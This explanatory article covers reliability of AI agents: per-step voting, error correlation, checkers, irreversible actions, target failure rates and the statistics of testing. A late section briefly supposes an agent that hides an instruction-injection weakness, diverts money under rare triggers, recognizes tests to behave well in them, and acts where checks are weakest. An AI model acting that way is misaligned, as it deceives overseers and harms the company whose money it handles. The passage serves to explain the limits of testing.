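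Silent errors are more dangerous because nothing prompts the agent to look again. A wrong amount in the Hack Club ledger causes no error message, and the agent treats it as correct in the next session. The tests in SlopCodeBench are hidden, so they don't alert the agent to faults either, though the agent still has all its code and could fix a fault if it found one.

Some errors are fatal even if the agent notices them at once. In another of Wang, Bai and colleagues' examples, an agent moving a database to a new system deletes the backup before it finishes copying the data. The agent can't recover the data afterward, but a harness that blocked the deletion until the copy was complete would have made the error harmless.

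## A million steps without an error, by voting on each step

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models that write out the whole solution in one reply usually fail beyond five or six disks, which need 31 and 63 moves.

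In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. Their system, MAKER, comes from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The researchers chose the puzzle, which an ordinary program can also solve, because they could make it as long as they liked and knew the right answer at every step.

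### One move per call

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the disks' current positions and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with a move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt.

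No call includes the earlier replies, so the model never sees a long history of its own mistakes, which led to further mistakes in the running-total experiments. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

Even one error per thousand moves would mean about a thousand wrong moves over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore samples each move at least three times and continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Two replies count as the same answer only if the move and the new positions match exactly.

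It also discards replies with "red flags", meaning those that are longer than 750 tokens or break the required format, for example by leaving a disk out of the new positions. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1, found three "legal" moves where there should have been one, and went in circles until it reached the length limit.

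### Why a lead of a few votes is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. A shared wrong answer is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the votes.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall, which gives:

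chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 0.99, then (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong choice about 99 times less likely. Raising the chance of a right choice to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Required lead (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of solving the puzzle | Average votes per move |
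|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Meyerson and colleagues wanted a 95% chance of success, and a lead of three votes was enough because GPT-4.1 mini got more than 99% of moves right. The formula shows that a three-vote lead is enough if the model errs on no more than about one move in 274.

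The number of votes stays low because the replies usually agree. At an accuracy p of 99%, the first three replies are all correct for 97% of moves. On average, each vote adds 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead, or 0.98 here, so reaching a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes.

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. At 99% accuracy, a task 99 times as long needs a lead of one more vote. Going from just over one million moves to 104 million would raise k from 4 to 5, so the total number of votes would grow about 124-fold instead of 99-fold. In general, the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln(s) for a task of s steps. The votes for each move can run in parallel, so the time taken grows only in proportion to s.

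These savings disappear if each call covers many moves, because two long replies rarely match exactly. By the researchers' cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, calls that each cover 100 moves would cost about twice as much in total as single-move calls, and calls that each cover 1,000 moves would cost about 17,000 times as much.

The full run needed more than three million replies, so the model's price mattered a lot. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it never made a mistake and needed only one reply per move.

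### What the method needs

MAKER started with a correct strategy and a known division of the task into steps. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and names planning and idea generation as the next things to try. The result therefore doesn't show that voting would help an agent that has to work out what to do.

Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. In the kettle refund, the program could easily compare two proposed refund amounts, but two good emails to the customer would almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though its mistakes would affect the vote.

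Each call must also receive everything it needs from the one before. In Towers of Hanoi, the disk positions and the previous move are all it needs. A refund agent, however, might pass on a summary that omits the customer's request for a replacement. If one handoff in a thousand lost something essential, only 37% of 1,000-step tasks would succeed, even with perfect voting. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off between long contexts and handoffs, and finds that dividing a task among fresh agents helps only if a long context does more harm than the handoffs do.

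The researchers tried a more general version of MAKER on multiplication. In this version, agents also had to propose how to divide the problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that agents can find the steps themselves, but multiplication has clear rules and a single right answer.

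### When the samples share an error

Voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. Suppose that on just one of the million moves, the model makes the same mistake 60% of the time. A vote with a required lead of three picks the right move only 23% of the time. Even if every other move were right, the chance of solving the puzzle would be 23%. Raising the required lead to ten would lower it to 1.7%.

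MAKER came close to this problem at step 10,241, when one peg held only disk 13 and another held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In some replies, the model read the stack from the wrong end and put disk 13 on it. The right answer won, but only after 18 votes. It helped that the wrong replies put disk 13 in two different positions in the new list, which split their votes.

In the full run, the first two replies were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain. An earlier test on 10,000 sampled moves hadn't shown this. The researchers ran that test twice, and no move went wrong both times. Discarding the red-flagged replies removed some of the shared errors in the full run, and the researchers think this may have been critical. They also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky wording can't cause errors in every reply.

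Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping. The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and one move per call, as in MAKER, and ran each version 50 times:

| Checkers per side | Moves | One reply per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
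|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most moves were easy, but with 12 or more checkers per side, o4-mini failed on a few of them more than half the time. When it failed, it usually chose the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly, dropping a checker from a long block of the same color.

That suggests the failure has more to do with notation than with long tasks in general. Pushkin and Abbé think numbering the checkers might help, since every disk in Towers of Hanoi has its own number, but they didn't test this. Their voting method also left out red flags, which they doubt would catch errors the model is confident about. But o4-mini's most common mistake on the hardest moves was leaving out a checker, which makes the board too short. A format check like MAKER's, which rejected any position that didn't contain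 all 20 disks exactly once, would have caught it.

LEAD, their own remedy, gives the model slightly more context. If the first replies for a move all agree, it accepts their answer. Otherwise, it has the model write out sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before, and takes a vote across them on the current move. This helps because a move can be hard when the model starts with it but easy when it comes partway through a sequence. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

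LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as simple voting on the 13-checker puzzle. It also accepts a wrong answer if all the first replies agree on it. This happened so often on the hardest moves that the researchers had to increase the number of first replies to 70 for two of the largest puzzles.

Agreement can be misleading in other kinds of work too. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates what happens when nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If one case in ten involves a shared fault, such as a false document that makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, that figure rises to 11.57%.

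If the shared fault makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, twice the overall rate. Checking the close votes then catches fewer errors than checking the same number of cases at random.

A common way to express the damage is as an effective number of votes. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, then:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition math, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't solve the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, 30 answers from one small model were typically worth about 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models were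 worth only 1.65.

These figures measure how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if the chance of a right vote stays above one half on every question despite shared causes, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added. Correlation only slows this down. If shared causes push that chance below one half on some questions, the majority will be wrong on those questions however many voters there are.

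Using several models helps if different steps are hard for different models, as in Checkers Jumping. It didn't help in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

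For the same reason, claims of extreme reliability from voting call for caution. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) divides business tasks into small actions, has several different models attempt each one, and takes the most common answer. It reports that 13 agents, each with a 5% error rate, can reach 3.4 errors per million actions, a 14,700-fold improvement. That improvement is 5% divided by 3.4 per million, so it appears to come from the formula, which assumes independent errors, rather than from a count of observed errors. If all the models made the same error on one action in a thousand, the real rate would be at least 1,000 per million.

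### Checking a step and trying again

Often it is cheaper to check one answer than to collect several. Suppose a checker catches a fraction d of errors, never rejects correct work, and sends the agent back to try again as often as necessary. Each attempt is right with probability p, wrong and caught with probability d(1 − p), or wrong and missed. Only a caught error leads to another attempt, so the chance that the step ends up right is:

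success per step = p / (1 − d(1 − p))

For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, this gives:

| Share of errors caught | Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.00% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 99.50% | 60.4% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.90% | 90.4% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.4% |

If a checker catches 90% of errors, the agent makes 1.01 attempts per step on average, compared with 3.06 for voting with a lead of three. But to match that vote's reliability, the checker would have to miss no more than about one error in 9,800. Checking is the better choice when a program can test the result thoroughly, or when the task needs no more than 100 steps. Voting is more useful when there is no good checker and the errors are mostly random.

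Real checkers also reject good work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) includes this in its formula. If c is the share of errors the checker catches, r the share of caught errors the agent fixes, f the share of correct steps the checker wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the agent then breaks, the new success rate per step is:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

A checker that helps an agent can start to do harm as the agent improves. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors, and the agent fixes 80% of the errors caught. The checker also flags 5% of correct steps, and the agent breaks 20% of those. If the agent alone gets 95% of steps right, adding the checker raises that to 97.7%. If the agent alone gets 99% right, adding the checker lowers that to 98.7%, because there are few errors to fix and many correct steps to break.

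Retries may also be less independent than the formulas assume. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) examines a programming agent that solved 76.1% of problems on one attempt and 81.2% within three attempts in the same context. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the failed attempts left in the context and estimates that they make errors seven times as likely at each step.

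That estimate is probably too high, because some problems are so hard for the agent that it would fail on every attempt. In the same paper, another agent, which started afresh each time, solved 33.2% of problems on one attempt and 49.5% within five. If its attempts had been independent, it would have been expected to solve 86.7% within five. Starting afresh still seems sensible, since models tend to repeat mistakes they can see, but these data don't show how much it helps.

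### When an action cannot be undone

Retrying works only if the failed attempt did no lasting harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always delete a mistake from an agent's context, but can only sometimes undo its effects on the outside world. In the retry formula, d should therefore count only the errors that the checker catches before they do permanent damage. If a checker catches 90% of errors but half of those have already done permanent damage, d is effectively 45%, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 90% to 57%.

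The check should come before the action where possible. The refund agent can propose an amount, and a program can compare it with the order before the refund goes out. Voting also requires separating the proposal from the action, because three agents that each issued a refund while voting would pay the customer three times.

To do this, a harness has to identify which actions are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility, with rules that account for how the agent uses each tool. The labels are still unsettled, since an AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 of the tools and only 75 matched the researchers' own. The paper's experiments with files and databases also show that whether an action can be undone depends on whether the software saved the earlier state and on what has changed since.

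A lost confirmation, like the one that can make an agent pay a coworker twice, is harder to handle. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents produced fewer duplicates when they had to check the outside system's state before retrying.

Even that check can mislead if the agent makes it too soon. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents on simulated services, including one where a new post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list. An agent that checks after ten seconds may find nothing and post again. Under the paper's rules, agents should wait out such delays and, where the service allows it, reuse the same identifying key on a retry so the service can recognize the repeat. If an agent still can't confirm that an irreversible action failed, it should report the result as uncertain or ask a person instead of trying again.

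## How many nines high-stakes delegation needs, and how they could be shown

How reliable an agent must be depends on how often it acts, how much damage its failures do, and how many of them somebody catches in time. A company can estimate each of these and calculate an acceptable failure rate. Showing that an agent meets that rate is harder, because each extra nine takes ten times as much evidence.

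### Working back from tolerable losses

Suppose a company will accept losses of L a year from its agent's mistakes. The agent does N tasks a year and fails at a share f of them. A share m of the failures slip past the company's checks, and each of those costs c on average. The company then loses N × f × m × c a year, so it needs:

f ≤ L / (N × m × c)

An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day for a company makes 3.65 million a year. If an uncaught mistake costs $200 on average, the company's checks stop 90% of the mistakes, and the company will accept losses of $50,000 a year, the agent can fail on at most 0.068% of payments, or one in 1,460, which is about 3.2 nines. The table shows what happens at two, three and four nines. The last column is the error rate per step the agent would need if each payment took 50 steps and all of them had to be right.

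| End-to-end success | Failures a day | Uncaught failures a year | Loss a year | Error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 3,650 | $730,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 365 | $73,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37 | $7,300 | 1 in 500,000 |

The agent needs slightly more than three nines of reliability per task, and four is more than enough. For a 50-step task, the exact target allows about one error in 73,000 steps. Each step therefore needs 1.7 more nines than the task as a whole, though an agent that repairs some of its errors can make more of them and still meet the target.

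Without checks, the company would need an agent with 4.2 nines. Checks that stopped 99% of mistakes would account for two of those nines, so the agent would need only 2.2.

A few huge mistakes can dominate the average cost. If one uncaught mistake in a thousand sends out $1 million, the average rises from $200 to about $1,200, and the company needs 3.9 nines. If the payment system then refuses any transfer above $10,000, the average drops back to about $210, which reduces the expected loss as much as making the agent nearly six times more reliable would.

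Some failures can't sensibly be given a price. For fatal doses, a hospital could instead decide how many it can accept and divide that number by N × m to get the agent's maximum error rate. Suppose an agent checks a million prescriptions a year, pharmacists catch 99% of its dangerous errors, and the hospital accepts one uncaught error every ten years. The agent then needs five nines, or seven without the pharmacists.

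### Targets in other fields

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for factories have used explicit targets for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and the IEC sets separate targets for systems that rarely have to act and for systems that act often or all the time. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the limits for a system that has to act no more than once a year:

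| Level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

Even the highest level asks for only four nines. That looks modest beside the payments example, but a shutdown system is itself a backup, and it does harm only if it fails on the rare day when something else has already gone wrong. (Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as one in 100,000, but that is the lower edge of the band.)

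For machinery that runs continuously, the limits are per hour. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of a related standard, puts SIL 3 at between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in 100 million. The per-demand and per-hour scales roughly agree for a system that has to act once a year, because one failure in 1,000 yearly demands is one in 8.8 million hours.

The best-known target comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. That goal is divided equally among the 100 or so potentially fatal failure conditions that a large aircraft is assumed to have. European rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow minor failures as often as once in a thousand flight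 hours, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*.

Requiring less than one failure in a billion hours makes sense for a fleet of aircraft, even if it sounds excessive for one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk. They also cite a requirement of less than one failure in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains.

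People make errors on individual actions far more often than these figures allow. HEART, a method for estimating human error that J. C. Williams published in 1986, assigns an error rate of 2% to a routine, fast task that takes little skill, and 0.04% to a familiar, well-designed task done by a highly practised person with time to correct mistakes. A shortage of time can multiply these rates by up to 11. At 0.04% per step, a person would complete 50 steps without an error 98% of the time, but the payments company needs a per-step error rate almost 30 times lower.

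Drivers do much better, at least on mistakes that matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has put their rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. This estimate is rough, since the two rates match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year.

### Why the targets can't simply be copied

A failure rate per hour means something different for an agent, because an agent can do so much in an hour. If an agent takes one action a second, a limit of one failure in a billion hours allows one error in 3.6 trillion actions. A thousand copies of an agent that makes one serious mistake every seven years would make one every two and a half days. Patel makes a similar point about coding agents, which would produce seven years' worth of human output in much less time.

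The right unit for a failure rate depends on when a failure can cause harm. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure per demand for one that only steps in during an emergency. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so they suggest that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Similarly, a payments agent needs a rate per payment. An agent that watches for fraud needs a rate per fraud, because a month without fraud gives almost no evidence of whether the agent would notice one.

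Safety targets also count only dangerous failures, while a benchmark counts every failure, including the Thinkingbox run that failed because the agent didn't put a ticket on hold. An agent with one nine on a benchmark might have three nines against serious harm, but the benchmark score doesn't show whether it does.

The aviation and machinery figures don't cover every cause of failure either. Pilz's limits apply to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults. So these figures are not evidence that anyone has built complex software that fails only once in a billion hours, or proved that it does.

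### How many clean runs it takes

If an agent's failure rate is f, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. To rule out a failure rate of f with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs that an agent with that rate would have managed them no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)^n to 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

If an agent runs a task n times without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Twenty runs without a failure, as in Thinkingbox, rule out only failure rates above 14%. The costs below use the average price per run that Li and colleagues estimated for Thinkingbox.

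| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | Cost with GPT-5.4 | Cost with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | $26 | $94 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $260 | $950 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | $2,600 | $9,500 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | $26,000 | $95,000 |

A company that handles millions of payments can easily afford to test for four nines at these prices. Grading may be a bigger problem than cost. In ShellBench, the model that graded the work disagreed with people on one criterion in ten, which is far too often to certify an agent that should fail at most once in 10,000 runs. Having people grade 30,000 runs instead would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

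Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time fails half as often as a 99% target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails 0.1% of the time has just a 74% chance. A tester can instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same 95% confidence. The agent with the 0.1% failure rate would then pass 92% of the time.

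Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem differently and ask what to expect next. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and the system then works for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it works for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. So an observer who knows only that the payments agent made 3,000 payments correctly in a test should give it even odds of making the next 3,000 correctly. At 10,000 payments a day, those next 3,000 would take about seven hours.

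Other evidence can raise those odds. If a developer's last eight systems all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its target. That is useful, but it can't replace a long test when the target is five nines.

Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability that aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also acknowledges this difficulty but still highly recommends statistical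 testing at SIL 4.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

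Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which suits many agents. If a system handles few inputs in real use but can be tested quickly, testing may be able to demonstrate even extreme levels of reliability. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. A company can run thousands of copies of its payments agent in parallel on invented payments, but it can't speed up testing in the same way for an agent whose tasks take weeks, or that depends on how real customers and other firms respond.

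Any change to the system also puts the earlier evidence in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. The only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures. An agent changes whenever its developer updates the model, adds a tool or rewrites the instructions.

### What clean runs can miss

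The 3/n rule works for random errors, which appear in some runs of a task but not others. It assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the agent's future work. It can mislead badly when failures are systematic, meaning that they occur whenever a certain trigger is present, because the test may never include that trigger.

Suppose a tester writes 100 different payment tasks and runs each 300 times without a failure. The 30,000 clean runs would suggest four nines, but the agent could still fail every time on invoices in two currencies. If those invoices make up 1% of the company's real work, a random selection of 100 tasks would leave them out 37% of the time, and repeating those tasks wouldn't help. For this kind of failure, the tester has only 100 independent observations, which rule out a failure rate above 3%. Showing four nines would take about 30,000 different payments drawn from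 the company's real work.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice and rewording it until the agent obeys. If an attack works one time in 1,000 and nobody stops the attempts, the chance that at least one of 5,000 tries succeeds is 99.3%. This is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability scores, so a good score isn't evidence of security.

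Failures can also happen together. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a day and fails on one in 10,000 on average might get one wrong each day. It might also work perfectly for 27 years and then get all 10,000 wrong in a single day, after an update makes every copy misread dates. A company could absorb one mistake a day, but the single bad day might bankrupt it, and a test before the update would give no warning.

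*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen on the internal platforms that banks use to build agents. If a shared template gives agents too much access, every agent made from it has the same fault, and testing each agent alone might not reveal it. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one such platform.

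Using different models as backups helps less than a simple calculation suggests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli imagine three separately written programs that vote once a second, each wrong on one vote in a million. The system has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour if the programs' errors are independent, but the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100 if they aren't. To show that the errors are independent enough, testers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

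Littlewood and Strigini add that even programs written by teams with no contact tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The voting experiments on Checkers Jumping had the same problem with repeated answers from one model.

Misconduct that appears only in some situations is the hardest case. If an agent would divert money only under a combination of circumstances that comes up once in a million tasks, there is a 97% chance that 30,000 test runs would never include it. If the agent can also recognize tests and behaves well in all of them, more runs won't help. Hsu and colleagues list agents that recognize tests among their open problems.

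Such an agent would also make the formula for required nines unreliable, because the formula assumes that checks catch a fixed share of failures. Honest mistakes are as likely where the checks are strong as where they are weak, but an agent trying to get past the checks would act where they are weakest. The share they miss, m, could then be close to 1 for the failures that matter most. The agent might also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

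To find or contain this kind of failure, testers have to search for triggers deliberately, examine how the agent reaches its decisions, or limit what it could do if it misbehaved. A count of clean runs is still useful, but only as evidence about ordinary errors on ordinary work.

### Does every nine take the same work?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow progress toward reliability a "march of nines". "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Patel in an October 2025 interview. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, but 11 years later he still considered self-driving far from finished. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

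He thinks software has the same problem when the stakes are high, because one mistake could leak hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. The Princeton researchers expect the same pattern for agents.

Butler and Finelli's data on debugging fit this claim for repairing bugs but not for finding them. In one small program, the failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. On the line they fitted to the data, each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, so a further nine took between one and two repairs at any level. But a tester has to find a bug before anyone can repair it, and that search takes about ten times as many inputs with each further nine. A bug that shows up once in 1,000 inputs takes about 1,000 inputs to find, and one that shows up once in a million takes about a million.

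Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running, too rarely for anyone to find them all by waiting for errors to appear.

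Patel objected to the comparison with cars. He argued that much of the decade was spent teaching cars to perceive the road and handle unfamiliar scenes, and that language models already have much of that general understanding. Moving an agent into a new job might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models provide without further work, and said they were still fallible and had many gaps.

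Benchmark results since then suggest that the early nines can come quickly on some tasks but not others. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 66% of single runs in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 0.7% in 2026, a gain of nearly two nines. On the retail tasks, the same two models failed 26% and 8%, a gain of only half a nine. These results are consistent with Karpathy's claim, which was about the amount of work and not the time it takes, and AI companies now do that work much faster than Tesla did.

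METR's graph provides little evidence about very high reliability. Marcus objects that it has no data at 95% or 99% success, so nobody can know that the trend continues there. Estimates of one model's 99% time horizon range from seven seconds to ten minutes, depending on which curve is fitted to the data.

### Nines from outside the agent

One reply to Karpathy is that people don't reach these nines either. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that because surgeons are known to make mistakes, a surgical robot that was only moderately dependable would often reduce the risk to patients. By HEART's figures, a practised clerk working through a 50-step payment alone would make an error in one payment out of 50. Companies can tolerate this error rate because a second person approves large payments, the bank can sometimes recall a transfer, and the clerk has no authority to empty the account.

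The same arrangements can protect a company from its agents. Rabanser and colleagues point to coding assistants, which became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. Karpathy suspects that remote operators do more of the work in self-driving cars than passengers realize, and that companies have moved the driver out of sight without fully replacing them.

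How much this helps depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record leaves nothing to undo, and an employee can correct an internal note. Notifying a customer is hard to take back, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. They say that, judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads records is less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for a person to approve with one click.

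The one-click approval is the weak point in this reply. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking its work. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research on this, including work on how well drivers take over from automated cars. If the approval records show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as much less supervised than the company claims.

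They also propose estimating m, the share of failures that the checks miss, by testing the reviewers. The payments company occasionally gives its reviewers a deliberately incorrect payment, blocks it before any money moves, and records whether they catch it. If reviewers catch 90% of mistakes in their first month and 50% a year later, losses rise fivefold even if the agent doesn't change.

Even this takes a fair number of trials. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and the same forged invoice may fool both the agent and the reviewers. Checks add nines only to the extent that they fail on different cases from the agent, and voting has the same limit.

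### Putting a limit on severity

Safety engineers object to any target that counts failures without accounting for their severity. In aviation, the permitted failure rate falls as the consequences get worse. Aviation rules also bar any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is (FAA, *System Design and Analysis*, 2024). For an agent, this would mean that one bad decision by the model should never be enough on its own to cause the worst outcome.

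The FAA also makes an exception for some equipment used in emergency evacuations. It requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability, because too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out the probabilities. Agents doing open-ended work are arguably in a similar position. For example, a transfer limit works even though nobody knows how often an agent will meet a forged invoice.

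Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure severity in their tests on τ-bench. They used a language model to check each conversation for rule violations and weight each one 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. To get the safety score, they multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracted the result from one. The most recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

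The researchers kept safety out of their overall score so that an average wouldn't hide a rare disaster, but the safety score has a milder version of the same flaw. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one with severe violations in 2.5% of tasks. A buyer would need to see frequency and severity separately, and the researchers report both. The severity scale also stops at 1, so a wrong refund rated high severity counts as much as any larger disaster.

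In the payments example, a failure rate of 0.068% keeps the expected loss within $50,000 a year, but a single transfer could still exceed that amount without the $10,000 cap. A daily cap on the total would limit the loss if every copy of the agent failed on the same morning. A program outside the agent has to enforce both caps, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions may also misunderstand its limits.

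### Minimum scores before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent out of a restricted trial, and raise them as the agent works more independently. They don't propose specific numbers. They also explain that the usual engineering definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, is hard to apply to agents because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure and nobody can list all the tasks and conditions an agent will meet.

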